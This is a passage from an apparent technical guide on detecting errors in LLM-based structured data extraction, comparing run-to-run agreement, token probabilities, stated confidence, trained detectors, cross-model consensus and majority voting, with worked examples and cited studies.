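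Kumar also objects that a threshold of 0.5 accepts most of the wrong values along with 99.4% of the correct ones. This is mainly a problem with the threshold, because with five runs the majority share falls below 0.5 only when no value appears three times. A company that wants to catch errors should start by flagging any value the runs don't all agree on.

The third study, *Consistency–accuracy correlation in hard-prompted LLMs for entity and relation extraction* (Yao, Nédellec and colleagues, 2026), tested four models on extracting relations from texts about plant health, such as which pest was found where. It ran each model five times and, for each document, compared the agreement between runs (Fleiss' kappa) with their average F1 score. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.30, so agreement accounted for at most 9% of the variation in accuracy between documents.

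This test probably understates the value of repetition for single fields. Yao and colleagues compared names strictly between runs, so "Japanese beetle" in one run and *Popillia japonica* in another counted as disagreement even though either could count as correct. Relations that no run found also lowered accuracy without lowering agreement. The runs also had little room to vary, because they used a temperature of 0.2 and sampled only from the most likely tokens.

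Their results are a stronger argument against using agreement to choose a model. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 had almost the same accuracy, with F1 scores of 0.527 and 0.524, but their kappas were 0.52 and 0.26. DeepSeek-V3 was the most accurate of the four models but only the third most consistent.

The evidence from text classification, where the output is one label for a whole text, is somewhat more encouraging. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023) reports at least seven runs per text at temperature 0.6. Accuracy was 19.4 percentage points higher for the 85.1% of labels on which all runs agreed than for the rest. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) gives the same figure, probably from the same data, so it isn't independent support.

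Even a 19-point gap in accuracy can leave most errors undetected. If 90% of the unanimous labels were right, about 71% of the labels on which the runs disagreed would be. Flagging those labels would catch only about a third of the errors, because unanimous labels are much more common. About 29% of the flagged labels would be wrong, compared with 13% of all labels, so a person checking flagged labels would still find more than twice as many errors as one checking the same number at random.

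### Token probabilities

If the provider returns token probabilities, a single run can give a finer measure of uncertainty than five runs. When a model writes a value without reasoning first, multiplying the probabilities of the value's tokens gives the chance that a run at temperature 1 would write exactly that text. Repeated runs estimate the same chance by counting. Five runs can hardly distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.95, because all five agree 95% of the time in the first case and 77% in the second. Fewer runs give even coarser scores. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) notes that three runs gave its labels only two possible scores, 0.67 and 1.0.

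Token probabilities predicted errors very well on handwritten land records in Bangladesh. Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, trained a small model to read the registers and scored each field by its lowest token probability. AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.97 across fields. The lowest probability suits numbers because one misread digit makes the whole number wrong. If seven digits have a probability of 0.999 and the eighth has 0.6, the average is 0.95 but the lowest is 0.6. Scoring by the first token alone gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.64 on the register's index pages, since the misread digit often comes later.

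The system now in use gives an index page a quick check if every field scores at least 0.99, and a full review otherwise. Of the 2,702 test pages that met this threshold, 19 contained an error. The threshold sent 97.2% of the pages with errors to full review, but about 73% of the pages sent there were correct. In 5 of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99% of the pages that met the threshold were correct, so Munim and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold and an audit when work starts in a new village.

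The same kind of signal was weak on radiology reports. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to extract how narrow each heart vessel was, on a six-point scale. Judged against radiologists' readings of the same reports, the model was wrong on 110 of 1,077 vessels. On its own, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at the model's least certain point had an AUROC of 0.58.

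A vessel counted as uncertain if its gap was below the median. The uncertain half contained 69 of the 110 errors, but only about 13% of its vessels had errors, compared with 10% overall. The gap was more useful in combination with other information. A statistical model based on the severity of the narrowing, the amount of calcium and the vessel's name had an AUROC of 0.805, and adding the gap raised it to 0.862.

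Differences between the two tasks may explain the results. Munim's model had trained on tens of thousands of similar pages, and most of its errors were misread digits, where the uncertainty falls on the digit itself. In the radiology study, 103 of the 110 errors were off by a single category, and some may have depended on how a reader interprets a radiologist's wording. An earlier step had also split the reports by vessel, and a mistake there wouldn't show up in the probabilities of the final answer.

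Reasoning causes a similar problem. If a model first writes that the total is 1,520.00 and then copies that number into the record, the copied digits will have probabilities close to 1 even if the reasoning could easily have produced a different total. Repeated runs have an advantage over token probabilities with current reasoning models because they sample different reasoning. Providers also don't always return the probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, couldn't get them for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

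### Stated confidence and model judges

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, because the model can write it next to each value in the same run, but it is often too high. In work on social science, agreement between repeated runs overstated accuracy even more.

In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had models rate texts from 0 to 100 on qualities such as politeness and formality, and counted a rating as right if it was close enough to the human one. They scored agreement as the share of ratings from repeated runs that fell within the narrow range containing the most ratings. On samples of 100 texts from each of four datasets, this score was worse calibrated than the model's stated confidence for seven of eight models. For GPT-5-mini, expected calibration error was 0.654 for repeated runs and 0.466 for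 stated confidence.

An error of 0.654 means the runs agreed closely on ratings that were usually outside the tolerance. That can happen when a model uses the scale differently from people, for example by rating most polite texts 85 where people give 65. Copying an invoice number doesn't involve a rating scale, so the result applies mainly to fields that call for a rating or judgement.

Wang, Deng and Yang also tried to correct confidence scores with labelled data. Two standard methods often cut calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but largely by moving every score close to the average accuracy. The corrected scores were therefore nearly useless for picking out errors.

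Another test used GPT-5-nano's ratings of sentences from US central bank meetings to estimate how the bank's policy stance changed with inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's ratings. Keeping only the ratings with a stated confidence above 90 lowered the model's slope to 0.026, further from the human result.

A company can also have another model judge each value against the document. Goh and Mueller compared several ways of doing this, but they work for Cleanlab, which sells a tool for scoring model outputs and whose own method was in the benchmark. That method sends a judge five differently worded requests and averages the scores. It had a higher AUROC than a single judge, a separate judge for each field, or average token probability. The benchmark didn't include repeated extraction, which would have been the natural comparison because running an extraction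 five times also takes five calls per document.

One of Cleanlab's findings, less related to its product, is that a judge that scored one field at a time found errors better than one that scored all fields at once. Scoring fields separately requires more calls, however, and one Cleanlab customer hit its provider's usage limits with records of more than 50 fields.

### Detectors trained on labelled fields

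Jin's and Kumar's studies both used agreement as a baseline for systems trained on labelled fields. Jin's system combines scan quality, the value's position on the page, and checks such as whether net plus tax equals the gross total. Its AUROC was above 0.90 on all three collections with both models. Kumar's system reached 0.928, partly by using a second prompt that has the model list whatever it finds in the document instead of filling in fixed fields. A detector that used only the agreement between the two prompts reached 0.828, compared with 0.744 for five runs of one prompt, though the detector had the advantage of training on labelled examples.

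Such detectors may do much worse on unfamiliar documents. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, trained one on the internal signals of a small model that locates each extracted value on the page. In one version, AUROC for whether the value was right fell from 0.914 on familiar types of document to 0.793 and 0.622 on two new ones. Kumar's detector lost less when he moved it from invoices to receipts, where it reached 0.858. Repeated runs need no training, so a company with a new type of document and few labels can still use them, but it needs some labels to find out what the scores mean.

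### Services that return a probability

Some providers now offer typed decision services, which take a text and either a yes/no question or a list of options, and return a probability for each answer. To check an extraction, a company could send the invoice and ask whether its total is £1,250.00. The probability may be badly wrong, so these services may not be a direct replacement for repeated runs.

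In *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 such systems on questions with known probabilities. In one task, the text gives the number of tokens of each color in a bag, and the question is whether a token drawn at random is red. If 12 of 20 tokens are red, the right answer is 0.6. The researchers then applied five decision thresholds to the systems' probabilities and counted a decision as wrong if the exact probability would have led to a different decision.

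OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made the wrong decision 0.1% of the time with yes/no questions and 16.5% of the time with multiple-choice questions. Ignoring the text and giving every option the same probability led to 13.9% wrong decisions, fewer than gpt-6-luna made with multiple-choice questions. Three of the 13 systems did worse than this rule with both types of question.

The researchers repeated the test on nine of the systems about 11 days later. Between 0.2% and 6.5% of decisions changed, depending on the system. For d1-ultra, yes/no questions had been more accurate than multiple choice on the bags in the first run. Of two later runs, one showed no clear difference, and in the other multiple choice was more accurate, although the model's name hadn't changed.

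None of these questions involved finding a value in a document, so the error rates don't carry over to invoices. The company should still use its own labelled fields to test the exact form of question it plans to ask, and repeat the test from time to time. Zhou and colleagues found that a correction that helped most systems on the bags made five of them worse at predicting human judgements.

### False alarms

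Runs can also disagree when none is wrong. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured this with factual questions such as naming one winner of an award in a given period. They varied the number of correct answers by changing the period. The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Confidence based on agreement |
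|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% |

Agreement fell even though the questions became easier, because the model spread its answers over more correct options. Grouping answers by meaning didn't help, since different correct answers don't mean the same thing. Confidence dropped nearly three times as much for the 70B model as for the 8B version, probably because the larger model can produce more of the correct answers. Switching to a better model could therefore cause more false alarms of this kind.

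The equivalent in extraction is a field that takes one value when the document contains several. If the Acme invoice lists a sales number and an accounts number, either could be correct for a field called "phone", and the runs may split between them. The researchers add up the probabilities of the likely answers, which makes sense for a question with several right answers. On an invoice, though, this would also raise confidence when the runs split between a right date and a wrong one. It is safer to ask for the accounts number, or to make the field a list.

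Similar values cause real errors as well as false alarms. Goh and Mueller list confusion between similar items, including dates, as a recurring mistake in their benchmark. A flag on such a field shows that it needs attention, but not whether the model misread the page or the schema didn't specify which value to extract.

Sorting the flags by field name helps to separate bad scans from vague field definitions. Bad scans tend to cause errors in many fields of a few documents, while a vague definition affects one field across many documents. Jin and colleagues addressed a common confusion of this kind by defining the net, gross and due amounts in their prompt and instructing the model to use the same figure for gross and due if the page shows only one total. Without that rule, runs could reasonably differ on whether to fill in the second field or leave it out.

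## Errors that every run repeats

In the tests on invoices, Jin and colleagues attributed the weak results for majority share to errors that all five runs repeated. A different measure of agreement would not have helped, because comparing runs does not reveal an error they share.

### Why a repeated error cancels out

Gun's breakdown of an extracted amount also applies to repeated runs. The output of run *r* is

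*z*ᵣ = *y* + *c* + *e*ᵣ

where *y* is the correct value, *c* is the error that all the runs share, and *e*ᵣ is the error specific to run *r*. The difference between any two runs is then

*z*₁ − *z*₂ = *e*₁ − *e*₂

The share of pairs that match, the share of fields on which all runs match, and the typical gap between runs depend only on these differences, so they would be the same whether *c* was zero or a million pounds.

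Gun extends the argument to yes/no fields. Yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and the addition, written ⊕, follows the rule that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. An error of 1 therefore flips the answer, and a second error flips it back:

*z*ᵣ = *y* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *e*ᵣ  and  *z*₁ ⊕ *z*₂ = *e*₁ ⊕ *e*₂

because *y* ⊕ *y* and *c* ⊕ *c* are both 0. The result is 1 when the two runs disagree, so disagreement again depends only on the errors specific to each run.

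Suppose five runs check whether a contract allows early termination, and only run 4 returns yes. Two quite different situations produce these outputs.

| | The contract allows it | The contract doesn't allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error, *c* | 1 | 0 |
| Specific error in run 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs 1, 2, 3 and 5 | No (wrong) | No (right) |
| Run 4 | Yes (right) | Yes (wrong) |

The company can't calculate from the five outputs which column it is in. The same is true of names and categories, although you can't subtract one from another.

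A shared error can change two common statistics, but the company can't learn anything from the change unless it knows what the statistic would have been without the error. One is a match rate with a percentage tolerance. The amounts 1,000 and 1,002 fail a 0.1% rule, but a shared error that adds 9,000 to both turns them into 10,000 and 10,002, which pass. The other is kappa, which depends on how common each answer is.

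With repeated runs of one model, *c* includes that model's habitual misreadings as well as errors from the scan, the prompt, the schema or the code that processes the output. To compare repeating a model with switching models, Gun ran one of his four models a second time on 500 company filings. The two runs gave different answers on 2.8% of the filings, about half the 5.3% on which the model differed from the other three on average.

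### How common repeated errors are

Tan and colleagues tested how well several methods detect repeated errors in answers to trivia and science questions. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones. The low AUROC on repeated errors follows largely from the definition. If every sample repeats the same error, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can have a lower entropy, so the AUROC can be no higher than about 0.5.

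Token probabilities did little better, at 0.46 to 0.63. A small classifier trained on the answering model's internal signals scored 0.75 to 0.86, the best of the methods that used only that model, but it requires labelled answers and access to the model's weights.

That study tested models from 2024 on questions with short factual answers, which the models gave from memory. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They altered each question in up to ten ways, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% scored at least 0.8. Consistency was still informative, since 94% of answers that scored at least 0.8 were right, compared with 66% of those that scored lower.

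The share of errors that were consistent ranged from 48% on the easier level of an analysts' exam to 83% on FinQA, whose questions require finding figures in companies' financial tables and calculating with them. FinQA is the closest of the four sets to data extraction. Identical runs would probably have repeated even more of the errors, because rewording a question can itself change a model's answer. Some of these errors may be due to mistakes in the answer key, which would cause a correct answer to be marked wrong every time.

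When questions are very hard, agreement between runs can be almost worthless as evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 graduate students, who asked OpenAI models each question 50 times at temperature 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The students wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the questions gpt-4.1 repeated a wrong answer at least 80% of the time for every student who asked. In a smaller check on newer models, 20% of high-agreement answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% from Claude Opus 4.7 were wrong.

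These rates are weak evidence of how often a model misreads an invoice, but one cause of repeated errors, the order of the options, applies to any field with a fixed list. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini fell from 50% to 29%. Its most common answer had the same content as before the shuffle on only 35% of the questions, so part of the earlier agreement came from the order of the options. The sample is small and the margins of error overlap. A schema normally lists its categories in the same order, so any preference for a position would repeat in every run. Shuffling the categories between runs would turn some of these repeated errors into random ones.

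Many current models reason before answering, which makes errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can run with reasoning on or off, and collected eight answers to each problem in five test sets. For both sizes and on all five test sets, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one mathematics test, the probability of a match for the smaller model rose from 38% to 51%. But the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. If the same holds for extraction, a company that turns reasoning on will get fewer wrong values, but its runs will repeat a larger share of those that remain.

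### A rule that changed the data but not the agreement

In Gun's study of annual reports, the yes/no field recorded whether a filing states a numerical limit that a loan imposes on the company, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Keyword rules picked out the relevant passages from 15,600 filings. Four open-weight models then read the same passages with the same prompt, and the same code checked their outputs.

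He first counted only limits found in the body of the report, then also counted limits in loan contracts attached to it, without running any model again. In 310 filings, all four models' answers switched from no to yes. In one of these filings, for example, a maximum ratio of 4.00 to 1.00 appears only in an attached credit agreement. The share of filings marked yes rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the model, while disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.30 points.

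The rule affected a result that a researcher might publish. When only the body of the report counted, the share of filings with a limit rose by about 13 percentage points between the early 2000s and the 2020s. When the attached contracts counted too, it rose by less than 8. The four models produced closely matching trends under either rule.

Correcting for chance agreement didn't show which rule was better. Cohen's kappa rose for every pair of models, while Gwet's AC1, a related statistic, fell for every pair. Both changed mainly because yes answers had become more common.

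Gun had models from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of the filings in full to find out how many limits all four models had missed, and he settled their differences himself. A limit appeared in 138 of the 140 filings where the four models had all answered yes, and in 16 of the 220 where they had all answered no. He had deliberately included many filings with loan contracts attached, where misses were more common, so he estimates that only about 5% of all unanimous noes were wrong. He estimates that all four models missed one in eight of the filings that state a limit.

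The Dawid–Skene model, a common statistical method, did not detect this. It estimates each annotator's accuracy and the probable right answers using only the pattern of agreement among annotators. When Gun fitted it to the four models' answers, the estimated probability that a unanimous no was wrong was less than 0.0001.

### Where repeated errors come from

Gun traced each of the 16 missed limits to its cause.

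| Cause | Limits missed |
|---|---|
| The prompt didn't ask for that kind of clause | 8 |
| The keyword rules hadn't selected the passage | 5 |
| The limit was a formula, and the code counted only plain numbers | 2 |
| A page break split the sentence, so the code couldn't find the quotation in the source and dropped the record | 1 |

The models did not miss a clause they should have reported in any of these cases. In the last one, all four extracted the limit correctly, but the code then discarded it. Neither a better model nor more runs would have fixed any of the 16.

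A prompt can also cause different models to make the same mistake. In another 56 filings, all four models found a loan limit but labelled it as something other than debt, usually a regulatory capital requirement, and a filter then removed it. The prompt's description of regulatory requirements mentioned leverage ratios, which loan contracts also use. Gun considers this a plausible cause, though not the only one.

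Vague definitions can cause a large share of the errors in a field, and rewriting them can remove most of those errors. In *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026) extracted 18 fields from 30 German doctors' reports on patients with multiple sclerosis. With their first prompt, five models each made between 9 and 14 errors on the patient's current immunotherapy, often because they gave something other than the name of the active substance. Trained medical staff made 11. After the researchers listed the active substances and their trade names in the prompt, each model made only 2 errors. They tuned the prompt on the same 30 reports, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

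Knap and colleagues revised their instructions for the Slovak drink-driving judgments in a similar way. Accuracy on fields with fixed categories rose from 52% to 70% overall, and from 40% to 92% for the substance the driver had taken.

Missing information in the document is another common cause. If a court judgment doesn't mention that the driver's licence was missing or revoked, the licence may have been valid, or the court may not have recorded its status. Knap and colleagues point out that the schema has to specify which of these inferences the model may make. If the schema has no "not stated" option, every run has to choose a value, and all the runs may well choose the same one. If the schema has this option, the instructions have to explain when to use it.

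### Whether a different model helps

Comparing runs of different models can reveal misreadings that only one of them makes, but not errors that come from the prompt, the schema or the code. A second model helps less if it makes many of the same misreadings as the first, and the published figures on how often this happens seem to conflict.

Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the errors that two models repeated. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found a lot of overlap. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options.

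The two percentages have different denominators. Suppose model A repeats an error on 100 questions. Model B gets 20 of these wrong, and on 12 of the 20 it gives the same wrong answer as A. The models then match on 60% of the questions that both get wrong, but B makes only 12% of A's repeated errors. The 9.6% also counts only errors that the second model repeated in every sample, which lowers it further. Free-text questions also have many more possible wrong answers than questions with four options.

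The first kind of figure is more useful to a company, because it measures how many of A's repeated errors would still go undetected after adding B. The low overlap may not last. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. In the finance study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors across 4,264 items, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. Some of that overlap is expected, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

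Both patterns occur in studies of real documents, sometimes in the same records. Poser and colleagues combined the outputs of three models from different companies, keeping any value that at least two models returned. The table gives the number of differences from the specialists' reference.

| Field | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Pro | o3-mini | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other medication | 5 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
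| Walking aid | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| All 18 fields | 58 | 60 | 52 | 36 |

The three models mostly made different errors on other medication, so the consensus removed many of them. On walking aids, the consensus did no better than the average model. All three models had the same prompt and faced the same difficulty in telling a patient who had no walking aid from a report that didn't mention one. When the researchers reread the 36 remaining differences, they judged only 8 to be real errors. Most of the others were borderline, such as a date of diagnosis off by a few days or months.

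In the Slovak judgments, a second model would have helped with one field but not another. Besides rerunning gpt-5.6-terra, Knap and colleagues compared it with another OpenAI model (GPT-5 for drink-driving and gpt-5.2 for driving bans). The table lists the kappas for the other model, the second run and the reference.

| Field | Second run | Other model | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence status (drink-driving) | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
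| Date the decision took effect (driving bans) | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.92 |

One model's answers on licence status rarely changed between runs, but GPT-5's answers often differed from them. Comparing the two models would therefore have drawn attention to a field that looked stable across runs. For the date, the two models gave almost the same answers and differed from the reference in the same places. A model from another company might have differed more.

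In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) used four companies' models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to extract 22 fields from 91 papers on AI for brain scans. All four agreed on 910 values, and 129 of these (14.2%) differed from the experts' reference. Most differed only in wording, but 43 (4.7% of the 910) were wrong in meaning.

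The unanimous values were less accurate on more complex fields. By exact matching, 96.6% were right on simple fields, 73.2% on fields of medium complexity, and 38.1% on complex ones, such as how the researchers had validated their system. The last figure comes from only 21 values, because the models seldom agreed on complex fields. Sanlier and colleagues left out eight values that all four models had marked "not reported". Gun found most of the shared errors in unanimous answers of this kind, so the true error rate may be slightly different.

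Models from different companies can agree perfectly and still all make the same mistake. *From API to Action* (Young, Fonseca and Poston, 2026) used four companies' models to extract details of 67 clinical trials of electrical brain stimulation, including whether the treatment was non-invasive. Every value the models returned for that question was yes. But one trial also included deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. All four models quoted the sentence that mentions it and still classified the trial as non-invasive. The schema had a single yes/no field for the whole trial, which may have contributed to the mistake, since the trial combined both kinds of treatment.

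A second model from a different company is therefore worth including when the prompt and schema are clear. If they aren't, all the models are likely to make the same mistakes, and rewriting the definition will help more.

### Reading a sample of unanimous values

Finding a repeated error requires information from outside the runs, and sometimes general knowledge is enough. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a paper on scientific data collected from the literature, explains that misread units and lost decimal points usually multiply a value by a constant, often a power of ten. A length that is exactly 1,000 times the usual size is suspicious even if every run returned it. But general knowledge can't expose a wrong date that is plausible, so the only way to find it is to check the document.

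The company can't read every document, but it can take a random sample of the values on which all runs agreed and check them against the documents. If 8 of 200 values are wrong, it can estimate that 4% of all unanimous values are wrong, with a likely range of about 2% to 8%. If none of 100 are wrong, the rate is probably below 3%.

A check for repeated errors should sample each field separately, because these errors tend to affect one field across many documents. Small samples are also enough this way. If every run gets the due date wrong on a fifth of invoices, a sample of 20 invoices has a 99% chance of including at least one of those errors. Gun recommends sampling unanimous yeses and unanimous noes separately too. In his results, the noes were wrong more often (16 of 220, compared with 2 of 140 yeses). For most extractions, the equivalent of a no is a field that every run left empty,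 which is easy to forget to check because there is no value to look at.

The person checking the values should work from the whole document and the company's own definition of the field, not from the passages and prompt the model received. Gun gave an outside model the same passages, prompt and code as his four models. It differed from them on 2.8% of the documents on which they agreed, but it could not have found a limit that the keyword rules had left out. It is also better to write down the correct value before looking at the model's, because a plausible answer is easy to accept.

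Readers also make mistakes, particularly if they are language models. Gun asked twelve more models a broader question about loan terms in 500 documents and compared their unanimous answers with the outside reader's. He then checked the 11 documents where they differed. The twelve models had missed a loan term in two, the reader was wrong in seven, and two were unclear. If he had not checked the documents, he would have counted all 11 as errors shared by the twelve models.

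It is best to do this check before relying on agreement for a new type of document, as Zhang and colleagues recommend in their finance study, and again whenever the prompt, schema or model changes. A random sample can still miss rare errors. If the brain stimulation researchers had read 20 of their 67 trials, they would have had a 70% chance of missing the one with implanted electrodes. When a rare answer matters, it is safer to search all the documents for words such as "implanted" and read every match.

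## Voting, discarding and human review

When runs disagree on a field, the company can store the value that most runs returned, leave the field empty, ask a person, or run the extraction again with a different prompt. This choice affects the number of errors, and leaving out difficult cases can also distort any statistic the company later calculates from the data.

### Four ways to handle a disagreement

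Every method starts by grouping equivalent values, with null counted as a value, and counting the runs in each group.

To take a majority vote:

1. Find the value that the most runs returned.
2. If two values tie for first place, return null.
3. Otherwise, return the most common value.

To discard unstable values:

1. Find the most common value and its majority share.
2. If the share reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.8 or 1, return the value.
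3. Otherwise, return null and mark the field as unresolved.

To use human review:

1. If all runs agree, return the value.
2. Otherwise, show a person the document and every value the runs returned.
3. Store the person's answer, and note whether the model misread the page or the instructions were unclear.

To retry:

1. If all runs agree, return the value.
2. Otherwise, change the prompt and run the extraction several more times.
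3. If the new runs agree, return their value. If they don't, discard the field or send it to a person.

The University of Maryland page suggests labelling data as unknown, inconsistent or known with low confidence, so that users can tell these cases apart.

A retry is useful if the new prompt addresses the cause of the disagreement. In the Slovak drink-driving judgments, one field recorded whether the driver had refused a test. A judgment that gives a breath measurement implies that the driver didn't refuse, but a model may not infer this unless instructed to. Knap and colleagues therefore have researchers read the evidence for such disagreements, decide whether the model or the instructions caused them, and revise the instructions before extracting again.

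Repeating the same prompt until all the runs agree is less useful. It works like a vote with many more runs, because it nearly always ends with the model's most likely value, whether or not that value is right.

A retry can also replace a right value with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts rescues, which replace a wrong majority answer with a right one, separately from regressions, which do the opposite. Ten rescues and eight regressions add only two right values to the total, and a developer who looks only at accuracy won't notice that the retry made eight right values wrong.

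### When a vote helps and when it makes things worse

Majority voting over repeated runs became popular through Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models reason through each problem many times at a positive temperature, ignored the reasoning, and took the most common final answer:

chosen answer = the value *a* that maximises Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*)

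where *a*ᵢ is the answer from run *i*, and 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With 40 runs, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for Google's PaLM-540B, compared with a single greedy answer. Weighting each answer by its probability did no better than counting.

The method works by adding up different lines of reasoning that reach the same answer. On the invoice with three ways to begin the reasoning, greedy decoding returned the wrong total. Each run at temperature 1 has a 60% chance of being right, so a majority vote over five runs is right 68% of the time.

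Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most likely value is wrong. If the model reads a due date correctly in 20% of runs and swaps the day and month in the rest, a majority vote of five runs is right only 6% of the time. More runs would lower this further.

The right value wins the vote if it is more common than any other value, even if it appears in fewer than half the runs. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer with only 20% of the votes can win if all the other answers differ from one another. Voting therefore works better when the wrong values vary, as with random misreadings of a long number, than when many runs make the same mistake, such as extracting a subtotal printed above the total.

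Voting usually helps some fields in a set and harms others. Suppose each run is right 85% of the time on 100 fields and 40% of the time on another 100, and each field has only one possible wrong answer. A single run gets 125 fields right on average. A vote among three or five runs gets 129 right, but a vote among eleven gets only 124, because the losses on the harder fields then exceed the gains on the easier ones. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier research that found the same rise and fall and explained it the same way.

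It would help to know in advance which fields to vote on. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested whether agreement among a few samples or token-level entropy could predict when voting would help, using small models on hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on most of the problems, and neither signal identified which ones.

The evidence on extraction is more favourable. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) had seven models each extract measurements and experimental conditions five times from 18 papers on a heart muscle protein. On average, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others. The last column below gives the share of values that were right in at least three runs.

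| Model | Average accuracy of one run | Worst and best run | Right in at least three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 94.1–96.7% | 96.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89.7% | 80.2–93.4% | 93.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 89.4–92.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4% | 89.0–93.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 87.8% | 79.9–91.9% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.5% | 78.4–95.2% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 85.6% | 75.5–93.0% | 87.9% |

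Voting improved on the average run for every model except Gemini. Kimi gained the most, 6.5 points, even though four of its five runs scored about 80%. Those runs must have made many of their errors on different values, so voting could correct them.

Voting barely changed accuracy on legal documents. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared single calls with votes among three identical calls for four models. On a set of 30 questions, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.40 to +0.41 percentage points. Voting corrected some wrong answers but also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

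### A thousand fields under five rules

Suppose the company extracts 1,000 fields. The model always gets 900 of them right and always gets 30 wrong in the same way. On the other 70, each run has a 0.7 probability of being right and a 0.3 probability of returning one particular wrong value.

A single run makes the 30 repeated errors and, on average, 21 random ones (70 × 0.3), so it is 94.9% accurate.

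A majority of five runs is right if at least three are right. On an unstable field, the probability of this is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

Voting therefore leaves about 11 of the 70 fields wrong (70 × 0.163), and the 30 repeated errors bring the total to about 41.

If the company keeps only unanimous fields, it keeps the 900 that are always right and the 30 that are always wrong. It also keeps about 12 unstable fields that all five runs get right (70 × 0.7⁵) and about 0.2 that all five get wrong (70 × 0.3⁵). That leaves about 942 fields, of which about 30 are wrong.

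| Rule | Fields with a value | Errors | Accuracy of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1,000 | 51 | 94.9% |
| Majority of five | 1,000 | 41 | 95.9% |
| Keep if at least four of five agree | 969 | 32 | 96.7% |
| Keep if all five agree | 942 | 30 | 96.8% |
| A person resolves every disagreement | 1,000 | 30 | 97.0% |

The last row assumes that the person is always right.

Compared with using the first run alone, the unanimity rule removes about 21 errors and about 37 correct values. Allowing one run to disagree is nearly as accurate and keeps 27 more fields, only two of them wrong, because in this example a 4–1 majority on an unstable field is right 93% of the time, compared with 70% for a 3–2 majority.

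The company shouldn't assume that its own splits are this reliable. In a second test, Romanov and colleagues had the models judge whether papers on lab-grown brain tissue met each of 23 reporting criteria. Where two human reviewers agreed, a 5–0 vote matched them 93.2% of the time, a 4–1 vote 65.0% and a 3–2 vote 55.2%. These were yes/no questions, so a 3–2 vote was hardly better than guessing.

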